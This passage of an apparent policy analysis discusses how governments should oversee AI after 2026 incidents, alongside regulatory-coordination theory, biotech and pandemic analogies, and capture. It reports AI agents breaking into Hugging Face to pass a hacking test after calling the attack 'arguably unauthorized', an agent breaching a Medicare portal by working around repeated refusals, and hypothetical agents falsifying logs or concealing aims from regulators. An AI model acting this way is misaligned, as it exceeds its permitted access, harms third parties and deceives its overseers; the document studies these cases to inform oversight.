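A taskforce began an urgent review, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the prime minister's department ran the review with five other bodies, including Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute. Some of these bodies were therefore helping to review their own response, and the government did not publish the review's findings. The federal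 police told Parliament that they had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

On November 10, Albanese's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and proposed a new AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to penalise developers that refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The review also suggested making it a criminal offence for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

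According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the proposed rules would cover security "across all stages of development and deployment" and apply to frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. Access to the Australian market would therefore be the regulator's main leverage over tests in other countries. The June test was of an internal agent that Australians could not buy, so the law will need to specify whether it covers such tests. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

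### Anthropic's three breaches

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during cyber tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. If the first breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. It is unclear when Anthropic first noticed the breaches, or whether it told any government before the announcement.

California's reporting duty probably did not apply, because there were no reported injuries. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made its own decision to stop, saying on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth breach in September. Anthropic carried out the main investigation itself, and the FTC's later inquiry includes the company.

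At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He added that it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found any. That would be much faster than OpenAI's notice, but the government would still depend on Anthropic's own search.

These breaches also show why it matters whether a regulator's authority extends to contractors. An inspector who could visit only Anthropic might be unable to examine the contractor's set-up that left the internet connection open.

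### Misalignment, security failure or both

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. The agents' conduct supports this. They were given an extremely difficult hacking test and searched for the answers instead of giving up. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found the answer. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

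Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This is compatible with misalignment, which does not require malice. The agents tried to pass the test by breaking into another company, which their developer had not intended.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to describing the incident as "rogue" AI or a loss of human control. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she blames faulty reward functions, the rules that score a model's behaviour in training, and says OpenAI had given the models the access to carry out the task. Faulty rewards are a common cause of misalignment, so her explanation does not rule it out. Her objection to the phrase "loss of control" matters more in practice,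 because if lawyers adopted her view, a developer could argue that a duty to report loss of control did not cover an agent doing its assigned task, however badly.

The attack was also a security failure. Better containment would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and agents that gave up when they were stuck would probably not have tried, so it makes little sense to assign the case to only one category. The Medicare breach was similar, since the portal was a dated system with a vulnerability and the agent worked around repeated refusals. Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the company changed its explanation.

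Who acts can still depend on how a case is labelled. Cybersecurity agencies fix vulnerable systems, and in Australia they did so within a week of OpenAI's email. But repairing the portal doesn't change the agent, which could do the same to another website. If the case is misalignment, someone also has to make the developer change the model or stop using it, and in 2026 no American or Australian regulator had a clear duty to do that. If it is corporate carelessness, an attorney general can sue, as Bonta did.

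A reporting rule should therefore depend on what the agent did. It could require developers to report any unauthorised access by their agents within a few days, whatever they believed about the cause. The cybersecurity agency and the body responsible for the model would both receive the report, and neither would need to wait for agreement on the cause. The Australian review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of both "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents", which would avoid some of the argument over which label applies.

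### Gaps in the law and gaps in effort

*Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), by the law professor Jacob Gersen, examines how statutes divide authority between agencies. Jurisdictions overlap when several agencies have authority over the same conduct and underlap when none does, and both can occur in the same area of policy. In the Hugging Face case, law enforcement, the FTC and California's attorney general could all investigate after the attack, but no agency had clear authority over the test. Another agency with powers to investigate afterwards would increase the overlap without closing the gap.

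Legal authority may not be enough either. William Buzbee, in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), argued that regulators tend to neglect a problem that many of them could address but none has to. An agency that takes it on bears the full burden but shares the credit, and if nobody acts, each agency can blame the others. The public does not know which agency to press. Buzbee compared such problems to a common pasture, though the danger is neglect rather than overuse.

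Buzbee's argument seems to fit the Australian police response a little. Computer intrusion was already a crime and several agencies knew about the breach, but apparently none of them reported it formally. The damage was small, though, so the police may have had better uses for their time. The argument fits the American response less well, because several public bodies opened inquiries once the Hugging Face attack was famous, probably because they could now gain credit for doing so. It better explains why officials neglect the dull work of inspection before anything has gone wrong.

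Gersen's and Buzbee's gaps need different remedies. A legislature has to create authority over internal tests where nobody has it, and name one responsible agency where several have authority and each waits for the others. A law that let every sector regulator inspect developers would close the legal gap but could create the neglect that Buzbee described.

The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), criticising reformers who treated any duplication in government as waste. Engineers build in spare parts because a system made of several unreliable parts can be more reliable than any one of them. This works only if the parts fail independently, so a second set of brakes is little use if the same leak disables both sets.

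In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting showed that agencies can do less when others have the same job. In his formal model, giving several agencies the same job can help a legislature whose aims differ from theirs. But if even one agency already wants roughly what the legislature wants, adding others can make matters worse, because each leaves the work to the rest.

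### Five regulators or one

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often any regulator would notice misalignment. Suppose five sector regulators each notice 30% of cases, and a well-staffed lead institution would notice 70%.

Each sector regulator misses 70% of cases. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same case is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Together they would notice about 83% of cases, compared with 70% for the lead institution.

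That result assumes that every case reaches all five regulators. A fault in a widely used model might reach them all, but a problem confined to hospitals would reach only the health regulator, which has a 30% chance of noticing it. If a fault appears in two regulators' fields, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 51%. The chance rises to 66% with three fields and 76% with four. So the sector regulators do better than the lead institution only if a fault appears in at least four fields.

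Some cases will fall outside the jurisdiction of all five sector regulators. Suppose the lead institution can examine every case, including those inside developers, and notices 70% of them. If 10% of cases fall outside the five jurisdictions, the sector regulators notice 83% of the remaining 90%, or about 75% of the total, which is still more than the lead institution notices. They notice fewer than the lead institution when the share outside their jurisdictions exceeds about 16%, because 83% of the remaining 84% is just under 70%.

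In the 2026 incidents, every breach began in a developer's own test, outside the ordinary reach of sector regulators. This does not prove that the true share of cases inside developers exceeds 16%, because most known cases come from developers' own disclosures. But the share would only have to exceed 16%, about one case in six, for the lead institution to be the better choice.

The figure also assumes that the lead institution has jurisdiction over every case, which would need a law as well. If 5% of cases fell outside its jurisdiction, it would notice 66.5% of the total, and the sector regulators would still notice more until about 20% of cases fell outside their jurisdiction.

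### When regulators miss the same cases

The 83% figure also depends on the regulators making independent mistakes. When all five rely on the same source, they all notice the problem or all miss it, so their chance of noticing it is 30%, the same as one regulator's. If this happens in a quarter of cases, they notice 83% of the problems in the other three-quarters and 30% in that quarter, or 70% overall. Their advantage over the lead institution then disappears, even if no case falls outside their jurisdictions.

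The table combines the two problems. Each figure is the percentage of all cases that at least one of the five regulators would notice. The comparable figure for the lead institution is 70%.

| Cases outside all five jurisdictions | Never rely on the same source | Same source in 10% of cases | Same source in 25% | Same source in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 78% | 70% | 57% |
| 10% | 75% | 70% | 63% | 51% |
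| 20% | 67% | 62% | 56% | 45% |

The Australian agencies show complete dependence, since all of them learned of the Medicare breach, directly or indirectly, from one email that OpenAI chose to send. The sector regulators in the falsified-logs case would be far more independent, because each could check the log against evidence from its own field.

Regulators that share no sources can still miss the same cases if some kinds of misalignment are harder to spot. Suppose half of all cases are conspicuous and each regulator notices 50% of them. In the other half, the model conceals what it is doing and each regulator notices only 10%. Each regulator still notices 30% of cases on average. Together the five would notice 97% of the conspicuous cases but only 41% of the concealed ones, or 69% overall. The lead institution would also find concealed cases harder to notice, so its rate would be above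 70% for conspicuous cases and below 70% for concealed ones. The comparison therefore depends on whether its access to training records and its specialist staff would help it most with the cases that sector inspectors are likely to miss.

A modest drop in effort is enough for Ting's warning to matter. If each regulator does less because it expects the others to be looking, and its detection rate falls from 30% to 20%, the five together notice 67%. They lose their advantage once each regulator's rate falls below about 21%.

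A government could also keep the five regulators and add the lead institution. If the lead institution's misses were independent of theirs, at least one of the six would notice 95% of the cases that all of them could see. With 10% of cases outside the sector regulators' jurisdictions, the six would notice about 92% of all cases. This is the strongest numerical argument for having both, but having both costs more and could worsen Ting's problem, because sector regulators might assume that the specialists have already checked the model.

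More regulators would also raise more false alarms. If each of the five sector regulators wrongly suspected 5% of sound systems, and their errors were independent, about 23% of sound systems would be suspected by at least one regulator. That may be tolerable if a suspicion only leads to a request for records, but it would be much more disruptive if each regulator could halt a model on its own.

These percentages count every case equally, so a falsified backup log counts as much as an agent that has taken control of a developer's research cluster, although the second could do far more harm. If cases inside developers tend to be more dangerous, the lead institution could be the better choice even when much less than 16% of cases fall outside the sector regulators' jurisdictions. But if the worst harm comes from agents connected to payments, prescriptions or the power grid, a simple count of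 cases would favour the lead institution too much.

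## Can a coordinating office make separate agencies act together?

Governments set up coordinating offices to share what each agency knows with the others and to get agencies to respond together. If the Financial Conduct Authority found the agent's false entries in a bank and told nobody, the same agent could go on working in a hospital, recording allergy checks it had never made.

### What the office can and cannot do

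In that example, a coordinating office could call the financial, health and energy regulators to a meeting, where they would learn that their odd cases involved the same agent. It could compare their legal powers and find that none could order the developer to retrain the agent. It could also choose which regulator should approach the developer, so the company didn't receive three conflicting requests. The British white paper of 2023 gave central officials some of this work.

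A coordinating office usually can't order a regulator to do anything. Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority its powers, for example, and an official in a central department can't use them on its behalf. Most coordinating offices also can't write binding rules or pay for a regulator to hire more testers. Many exist only because a president or prime minister wanted them, and a successor can close them.

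Whether a coordinating office can make agencies act together depends on why they are failing to do so. If each agency doesn't know what the others know, a meeting may be enough. If two of them want to lead, someone senior can choose between them. But if no agency has the necessary power, or the one that has it would rather use its staff for something else, the office can ask for action but can't require it.

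An office close to the head of government often has more influence than its legal powers suggest. A cabinet secretary who ignores a White House request risks annoying the president, who can dismiss the secretary. This influence lasts only as long as the president cares about the subject.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

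Clayton also became Trump's AI "czar", a job that the venture capitalist David Sacks held at the start of Trump's second term and left earlier in 2026. Sacks still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and takes part in the Force from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

The Force has a weak legal basis. Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, acknowledged that advanced AI needs "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to a later order, of September 29. But that order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, only tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and asks for a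 proposed legal definition within 60 days. The Force's terms come from its own charter, which it had formally adopted by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

Under its charter, the Super Intelligence Force will review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents. It can recommend better responses "under existing authorities", and officials expect the industry to remain the main manager of risk, Hindustan Times reports, citing The Wall Street Journal. The charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the Force decides that they should, it will probably need Congress to pass a law, because a federal duty covering every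 developer is hard to find in existing law.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If that period began at its first meeting on October 15, the report is due by February 12, 2027. Officials could then extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency.

At that first meeting, the Force set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Sacks is leading a study of the risks. Its subjects include "model control and accountability", which could cover misalignment, but the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's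 Risks*.

The leaders bring the powers of their own agencies, which don't always match the work of their committees. Ferguson's FTC is already investigating the main AI developers. Kupor's agency manages federal employees and doesn't regulate banks or power companies, so his committee will need the energy and financial regulators to cooperate. The government staff who can test a model are in the Commerce Department's testing centre, which reports to the White House only informally.

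Clayton's main job is director of national intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to get the intelligence agencies to work together. The director has a statute, a permanent staff and a large say in the agencies' budgets, all of which Clayton lacks as head of the Force.

### What the Force has achieved so far

The Force's clearest result is a set of deadlines for the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump reached in September with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of the Force and the six companies agreed on the dates at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. By January 31, the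 companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. The Force obtained these dates within two months of its creation, when the FRONTIER Act had not yet come to a vote.

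But the companies hire the auditors, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date. Kupor has said that the government won't simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports his suggestion that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still check their findings and take enforcement action. Officials would need a legal basis for that, and the most promising may be the FTC's power over deceptive practices, which it has long used against companies that break their published privacy promises. A developer that falsely claimed in public to have alignment controls could face a similar case, though it would be harder to bring one against a developer whose controls were real but poor.

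Michael's committee is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.) In the Medicare case, a good coordinating office could have cut most of the nine days the news took to pass through the Australian government. Only a duty on the developer, or an inspector with access to its records, could have shortened OpenAI's 83-day delay.

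The Force must also reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who are senior enough to commit their parts of the government, but also to block recommendations they dislike. Clayton can't overrule them without Trump's support.

Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or only publicity. The December dates partly address Gottheimer's question. Trahan's objection still stands, because a president who lost interest in the accord could let it lapse without telling anyone.

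### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has set up a smaller coordinating body of its own. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum on October 13 and announced it on November 5. It is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force. Blanche or two of his deputies will lead it, and the FBI, the National Security Division, the Antitrust Division and several other parts of the department will each send a representative, according to ExecutiveGov.

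The DOJ task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, settles overlaps between investigations and recommends priorities. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the memorandum does not seem to require the task force's approval, but that notification alone tends to slow investigations. To limit delays, the memorandum lets prosecutors skip notification in urgent cases.

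This task force is much more likely than Clayton's Force to get its members to act together, because they all work for the attorney general. If two US attorneys' offices want the same case, Blanche can decide between them. Coordination is easiest where someone already has the power to command, which is possible within a single department. But the regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies are spread across different departments, and some are independent of any department.

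The task force's remit is misuse, but Stephen Weiss, one of its leaders, described a somewhat wider aim that includes pressing companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave. It has also taken over the staff and cases of the department's earlier AI task force, which was created to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The earlier body's founding memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The body that coordinates federal AI prosecutions has therefore inherited the work of challenging state rules, although California's law was the nearest thing to a reporting duty when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

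### Biotechnology and the laws already on the books

The Force will have to rely on existing authorities, as the Reagan administration did when genetic engineering was new. In 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It assumed that the risks of an engineered product depended on the product, not on how it was made, so existing laws would be enough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would regulate plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides. When a product concerned more than one agency, the framework called for a lead agency and coordinated reviews.

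This worked well for the main engineered crops. For maize that makes its own insecticide, for example, the USDA oversaw the field trials, the EPA assessed the insecticide, and the FDA consulted with companies on food safety. Developers knew which agencies to approach, and Congress didn't have to pass a new law. Engineered varieties now account for more than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton.

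Even crops that all three agencies could oversee sometimes caused trouble. In 1998, the EPA approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed but not for people, because it could not rule out an allergic reaction. Two years later, an environmental coalition found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. The EPA's approval depended on farmers and grain companies keeping StarLink separate from maize meant for people, and no agency had made sure that they did. A regulator that approved an AI model for one use might have the same difficulty if people could easily use the model for others.

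Agencies did worse with products that the old laws weren't written to cover. In December 2003, the FDA announced it saw no reason to regulate GloFish, aquarium fish engineered to glow, because people don't eat aquarium fish and it had no evidence that these posed more danger to the environment than ordinary ones. No other federal agency stepped in, and the fish went on sale without a federal review. The FDA may well have been right about the risk, but it is a food and drug agency, and the main concern about an escaped fish is ecological. When opponents sued, a federal court held that it could not review the FDA's decision not to act.

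The law itself had a gap in the case of engineered bluegrass. The lawn company Scotts developed a Kentucky bluegrass that tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate. The USDA's rules covered engineered plants with a link to a plant pest, and many had one because developers often used genetic material from bacteria or viruses that attack plants. Scotts instead used genes from other plants and fired them into the cells with a gene gun. In July 2011, the department concluded that it had no authority over the grass under those rules. Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack could only write to Scotts and urge it to work with growers who wanted to keep their seed free of the new variety.

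An earlier Scotts grass, a bentgrass for golf courses, had the same herbicide tolerance but did contain pest DNA, so the USDA's rules applied. When it spread from a trial in Oregon, the department fined the company $500,000. The two similar grasses were treated very differently because of the DNA their developer chose to use. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold could have the same weakness. The Office of Science and Technology Policy could identify the bluegrass gap but not close it. The USDA tried to close it in 2020 with rules based on a plant's new trait, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024.

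The AquAdvantage salmon had a regulator, the FDA, but a decision took 20 years. AquaBounty gave Atlantic salmon a growth hormone gene from another species so that they would reach market size sooner, and approached the FDA in 1995. The agency did not publish guidance explaining its approach until 2009, when it said it would treat the added DNA in an animal as a veterinary drug. It approved the salmon in November 2015. Congress then held up imports over labelling until 2019, and Americans could not buy the fish until 2021. AquaBounty stopped farming fish at the end of 2024.

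The delay had other causes besides the framework. The salmon was the first engineered animal the FDA had considered for food, and fishing states and consumer groups fought it. A single biotechnology agency would have faced the same opposition. But the coordinating office did little to speed up the review and may have slowed it. The journalist Jon Entine reported in Slate in December 2012 that the White House had held back the FDA's environmental assessment for political reasons. The FDA published it that month.

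The White House didn't publish a full update of the agencies' roles until January 2017, more than 30 years after the original, even though the gaps were well known in the field. The framework's record suggests that a coordinating office can divide up familiar products quickly and cheaply, but struggles when something new needs a power that no agency has. A misaligned model inside its developer's own network looks much more like the second case, the bluegrass, than the first, the maize.

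### Britain's lead departments and Covid-19

In Britain, each major risk has a lead government department that prepares for it and takes charge if it happens. The health department led on pandemics, while the Cabinet Office coordinated the rest of government. This avoids arguments about who should start and gives the job to people who know the subject.

The UK's response to Covid-19 extended well beyond health, as ministers closed schools, restricted travel and paid the wages of millions of workers. The health department couldn't make the education department plan for school closures or the Treasury plan for an economic shutdown, and before 2020 neither had done so adequately. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, described the structures for emergency planning as "labyrinthine". It recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies,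 meaning those that affect the whole of society and government.

The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead on such emergencies. The office would still be a coordinating body, but it would have a duty to check other departments' preparations. It would also help them fix problems and report persistent failures directly to a single cabinet-level committee, whose ministers could give orders. The inquiry also called for an independent statutory body to assess how well prepared the country was.

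In its January 2025 reply, the government agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office's role but kept lead departments responsible for the risks in their own fields. A reasonable argument for this is that a department may prepare less carefully if it expects the Cabinet Office to take over.

Moving the lead to the centre also wouldn't guarantee attention. The Cabinet Office had had an emergency planning coordination unit since 2001, and it did not prevent the failures the inquiry described. A cabinet subcommittee on threats and hazards last met in 2017, and the government formally abolished it in July 2019, a few months before the pandemic. Officials spent much of that period preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The inquiry found that the old structure failed, but it could not test whether a stronger Cabinet Office would have done better under the same pressures.

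The lead-department model would probably be good enough if an AI agent failed in one hospital or one bank. If the same agent failed in payments, prescriptions and the power grid on the same day, Britain would face the problem it had in 2020, when one department was in charge but most of the necessary powers lay elsewhere. Prime Minister Burnham's AI Cabinet Committee could step in, but it would need officials to watch for trouble between its meetings.

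### The pandemic office in the White House

American experience with pandemics mostly bears on whether a coordinating office lasts. The Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence inside the National Security Council, and in 2018 the first Trump administration dissolved it and moved its staff to other teams. After Covid-19, Congress decided to make it harder for a president to dissolve such an office. A law passed in December 2022 created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House to advise the president and coordinate the agencies. It opened in summer 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor.

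The office faced an early test in March 2024, when officials found the H5N1 bird flu virus in American dairy cattle. The outbreak concerned the USDA as an animal disease, the FDA because of the milk supply, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because farm workers were catching it. Friedrichs's office could bring these agencies together, but the USDA had the legal power to require tests before dairy cows crossed state lines, and it did so in April. Even if other agencies wanted more testing sooner, the office couldn't order it.

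In 2025, while bird flu was still spreading, the second Trump administration left the office without a director of its own and with almost no staff. It gave some of the office's work to an official at the National Security Council, who resigned that summer. The office still existed legally because Congress had not repealed the law that created it, but the law had not kept it staffed.

Legislation alone probably would not make a coordinating office for AI permanent. Congress can require an office to exist and fund it, but it is hard to make a president use it. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be even easier to neglect, because the post has no authorised budget. A regulator that issues licences and collects fees is harder to abandon, because companies need its decisions and will complain if nobody makes them.

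### Coordination with legal force

Some forms of coordination carry legal force. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that Congress often gives several agencies authority over the same problem, and that improving coordination can be more practical than merging the agencies. The tools they describe include duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules, and White House management.

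Coordination tools vary greatly in strength. Agencies often sign memoranda of understanding, which set out who will do what, but courts generally won't enforce them. A law can go further and require an agency to consult another before it acts, and to explain publicly if it rejects the advice. It can also require the other agency's consent.

Under American hydropower law, other agencies can shape a dam's license without a White House office having to persuade the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which issues it. The commission must normally accept the recommendations of fish and wildlife agencies unless it publishes its reasons for finding them inconsistent with the law. If the dam is on certain federal land, such as a national forest, the department in charge of the land can impose conditions that the commission must include in the license.

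Courts can enforce such a duty, as the salmon case shows. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies on actions that may affect protected species. In November 2020, a federal judge ruled that the FDA had broken this law and another environmental law by not properly assessing what would happen if the engineered salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. He left the approval in place but sent the assessment back to the FDA. The 1986 framework had given opponents no comparable duty to enforce.

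Freeman and Rossi also discuss a case in which joint rules succeeded. The EPA regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets fuel economy standards, which largely concern the same engines. In 2010, the two agencies issued a combined set of standards, so manufacturers did not have to meet two uncoordinated ones. The White House helped bring about the agreement, and Freeman worked on it there, so she is describing an effort she took part in. The joint rules succeeded partly because each agency could already write binding rules on its own. The car companies also had a strong reason to prefer a single set.

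A legislature could apply these tools to the agent that falsified its logs. It could require the bank, health and energy regulators to report any suspected model fault within a few days to the body that oversees the developer. That body would have to state in writing whether it would order a repair and why. For a serious fault, the law could bar the developer from supplying the agent to banks or hospitals again until both the developer's regulator and the sector regulator agreed.

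A duty to notify takes little effort to meet, though it may bury the developer's regulator in trivial reports. A requirement for consent gives every agency a veto and could delay a useful product, as happened with the salmon. Someone must also be able to see when an agency breaks its duty. Environmental groups could sue over the salmon because the FDA had published its approval and its assessment. Reports about faults in AI models are often confidential, so outsiders might never learn that a regulator had ignored one unless the law required some publication or gave a legislative committee access.

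Legal coordination does not create powers that no agency has. If no body can order a developer to change a model, a duty to consult will leave agencies better informed but still unable to order the change. Legal coordination works best once a legislature has given some body authority over developers. It could then replace much of what a White House office does by persuasion.

### The same dispute inside Congress

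Congress divides its work in a similar way. Each House committee that might have considered the Obernolte–Trahan draft could have delayed it or demanded changes within its jurisdiction. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, some members wanted a single panel on AI.

In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined to rule out a select committee on AI. In November, some of the incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on December 1 he lost the election for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports such a committee.

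A select committee can be a coordinating office or something stronger, depending on its powers. Many can hold hearings and publish reports but can't send a bill to the full chamber, so the existing committees still decide which bills get there. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can write legislation. If an AI committee only held hearings, the incoming chairs of the existing committees would lose some publicity but little power, whereas several of them would lose one of the most important subjects of the next two years if it could write the law on frontier developers.

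The chairs have an interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but they also have a fair argument. The members who oversee banks or medicines know those fields, and a new committee would have to learn them, as a new AI regulator would. If the old committees kept their jurisdiction, a select committee would also give officials one more panel to satisfy.

Past attempts to merge committees have gone badly. In 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called Congress's oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional", and noted that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. Congress soon reorganised the intelligence agencies, as the commission had proposed, and created the post Clayton now holds. It was much less willing to reorganise itself, and many committees kept their share of homeland security oversight.

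The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force normally answer to different Senate committees: Clayton to Intelligence, Michael to Armed Services, Ferguson to Commerce, and Kupor to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Each committee could ask about one part of the Force's work and hear that someone else was responsible for the rest. A select committee could question all four together, even if it had no power to write a bill. The Senate would have to vote to create one, and the chairs who object to it would be among those voting.

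## Is one regulator easier to capture than many?

Opponents of a lead institution worry that the industry would have only one regulator to capture, while supporters worry that sector regulators would have too little expertise to resist capture.

### How an industry gains influence

To check whether a model hides its aims, a regulator needs the developer's training records and often the developer's help in reading them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, explains that officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the companies, which have interests of their own. Rapid change and the concentration of resources in a few firms make the problem worse. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* claims that the American and British AI safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI, or let the companies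 set them. Such standards may still be good, but the safety institutes would find it harder to notice if they weren't.

People also move between regulators and industry. In a 2018 study of American patent examiners, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. An AI inspector could earn far more at a developer than in government, which gives her a reason to avoid offending developers.

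A strict rule can cost a developer billions, while each member of the public gains only a small reduction in risk. So the developer will send lawyers to every hearing, and almost nobody else will. Callander (2025) adds in *Regulating AI* that a new industry gains political standing as it grows, so lawmakers who wait to regulate it face a stronger opponent.

The public isn't always passive, though. Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September drew 165 million views, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), and Bernie Sanders introduced his bill for a new department within days.

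### Telling capture from ordinary influence

In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, and would take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

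They propose a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should first define the public interest in terms that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they should show that the industry intended this change and did something that plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or that some companies benefited isn't enough.

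Few cases pass Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. They think the closest may be the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market and, according to Townhall, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Even there, they think the proof that the airlines caused this is incomplete. They accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are more common.

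They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Capture can also be "corrosive", meaning that companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In the older idea of capture, established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. These two kinds call for different remedies, and critics of AI regulation usually have the older one in mind.

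The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests using the aims that a legislature wrote into law. A statute requiring a lead institution to find and stop misalignment would give outsiders a standard for judging the institution. The statutes of bank and medicines regulators don't mention misalignment, so capture would be harder to prove if one of these regulators ignored it to please an AI company.

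### Dean Ball's chokepoint

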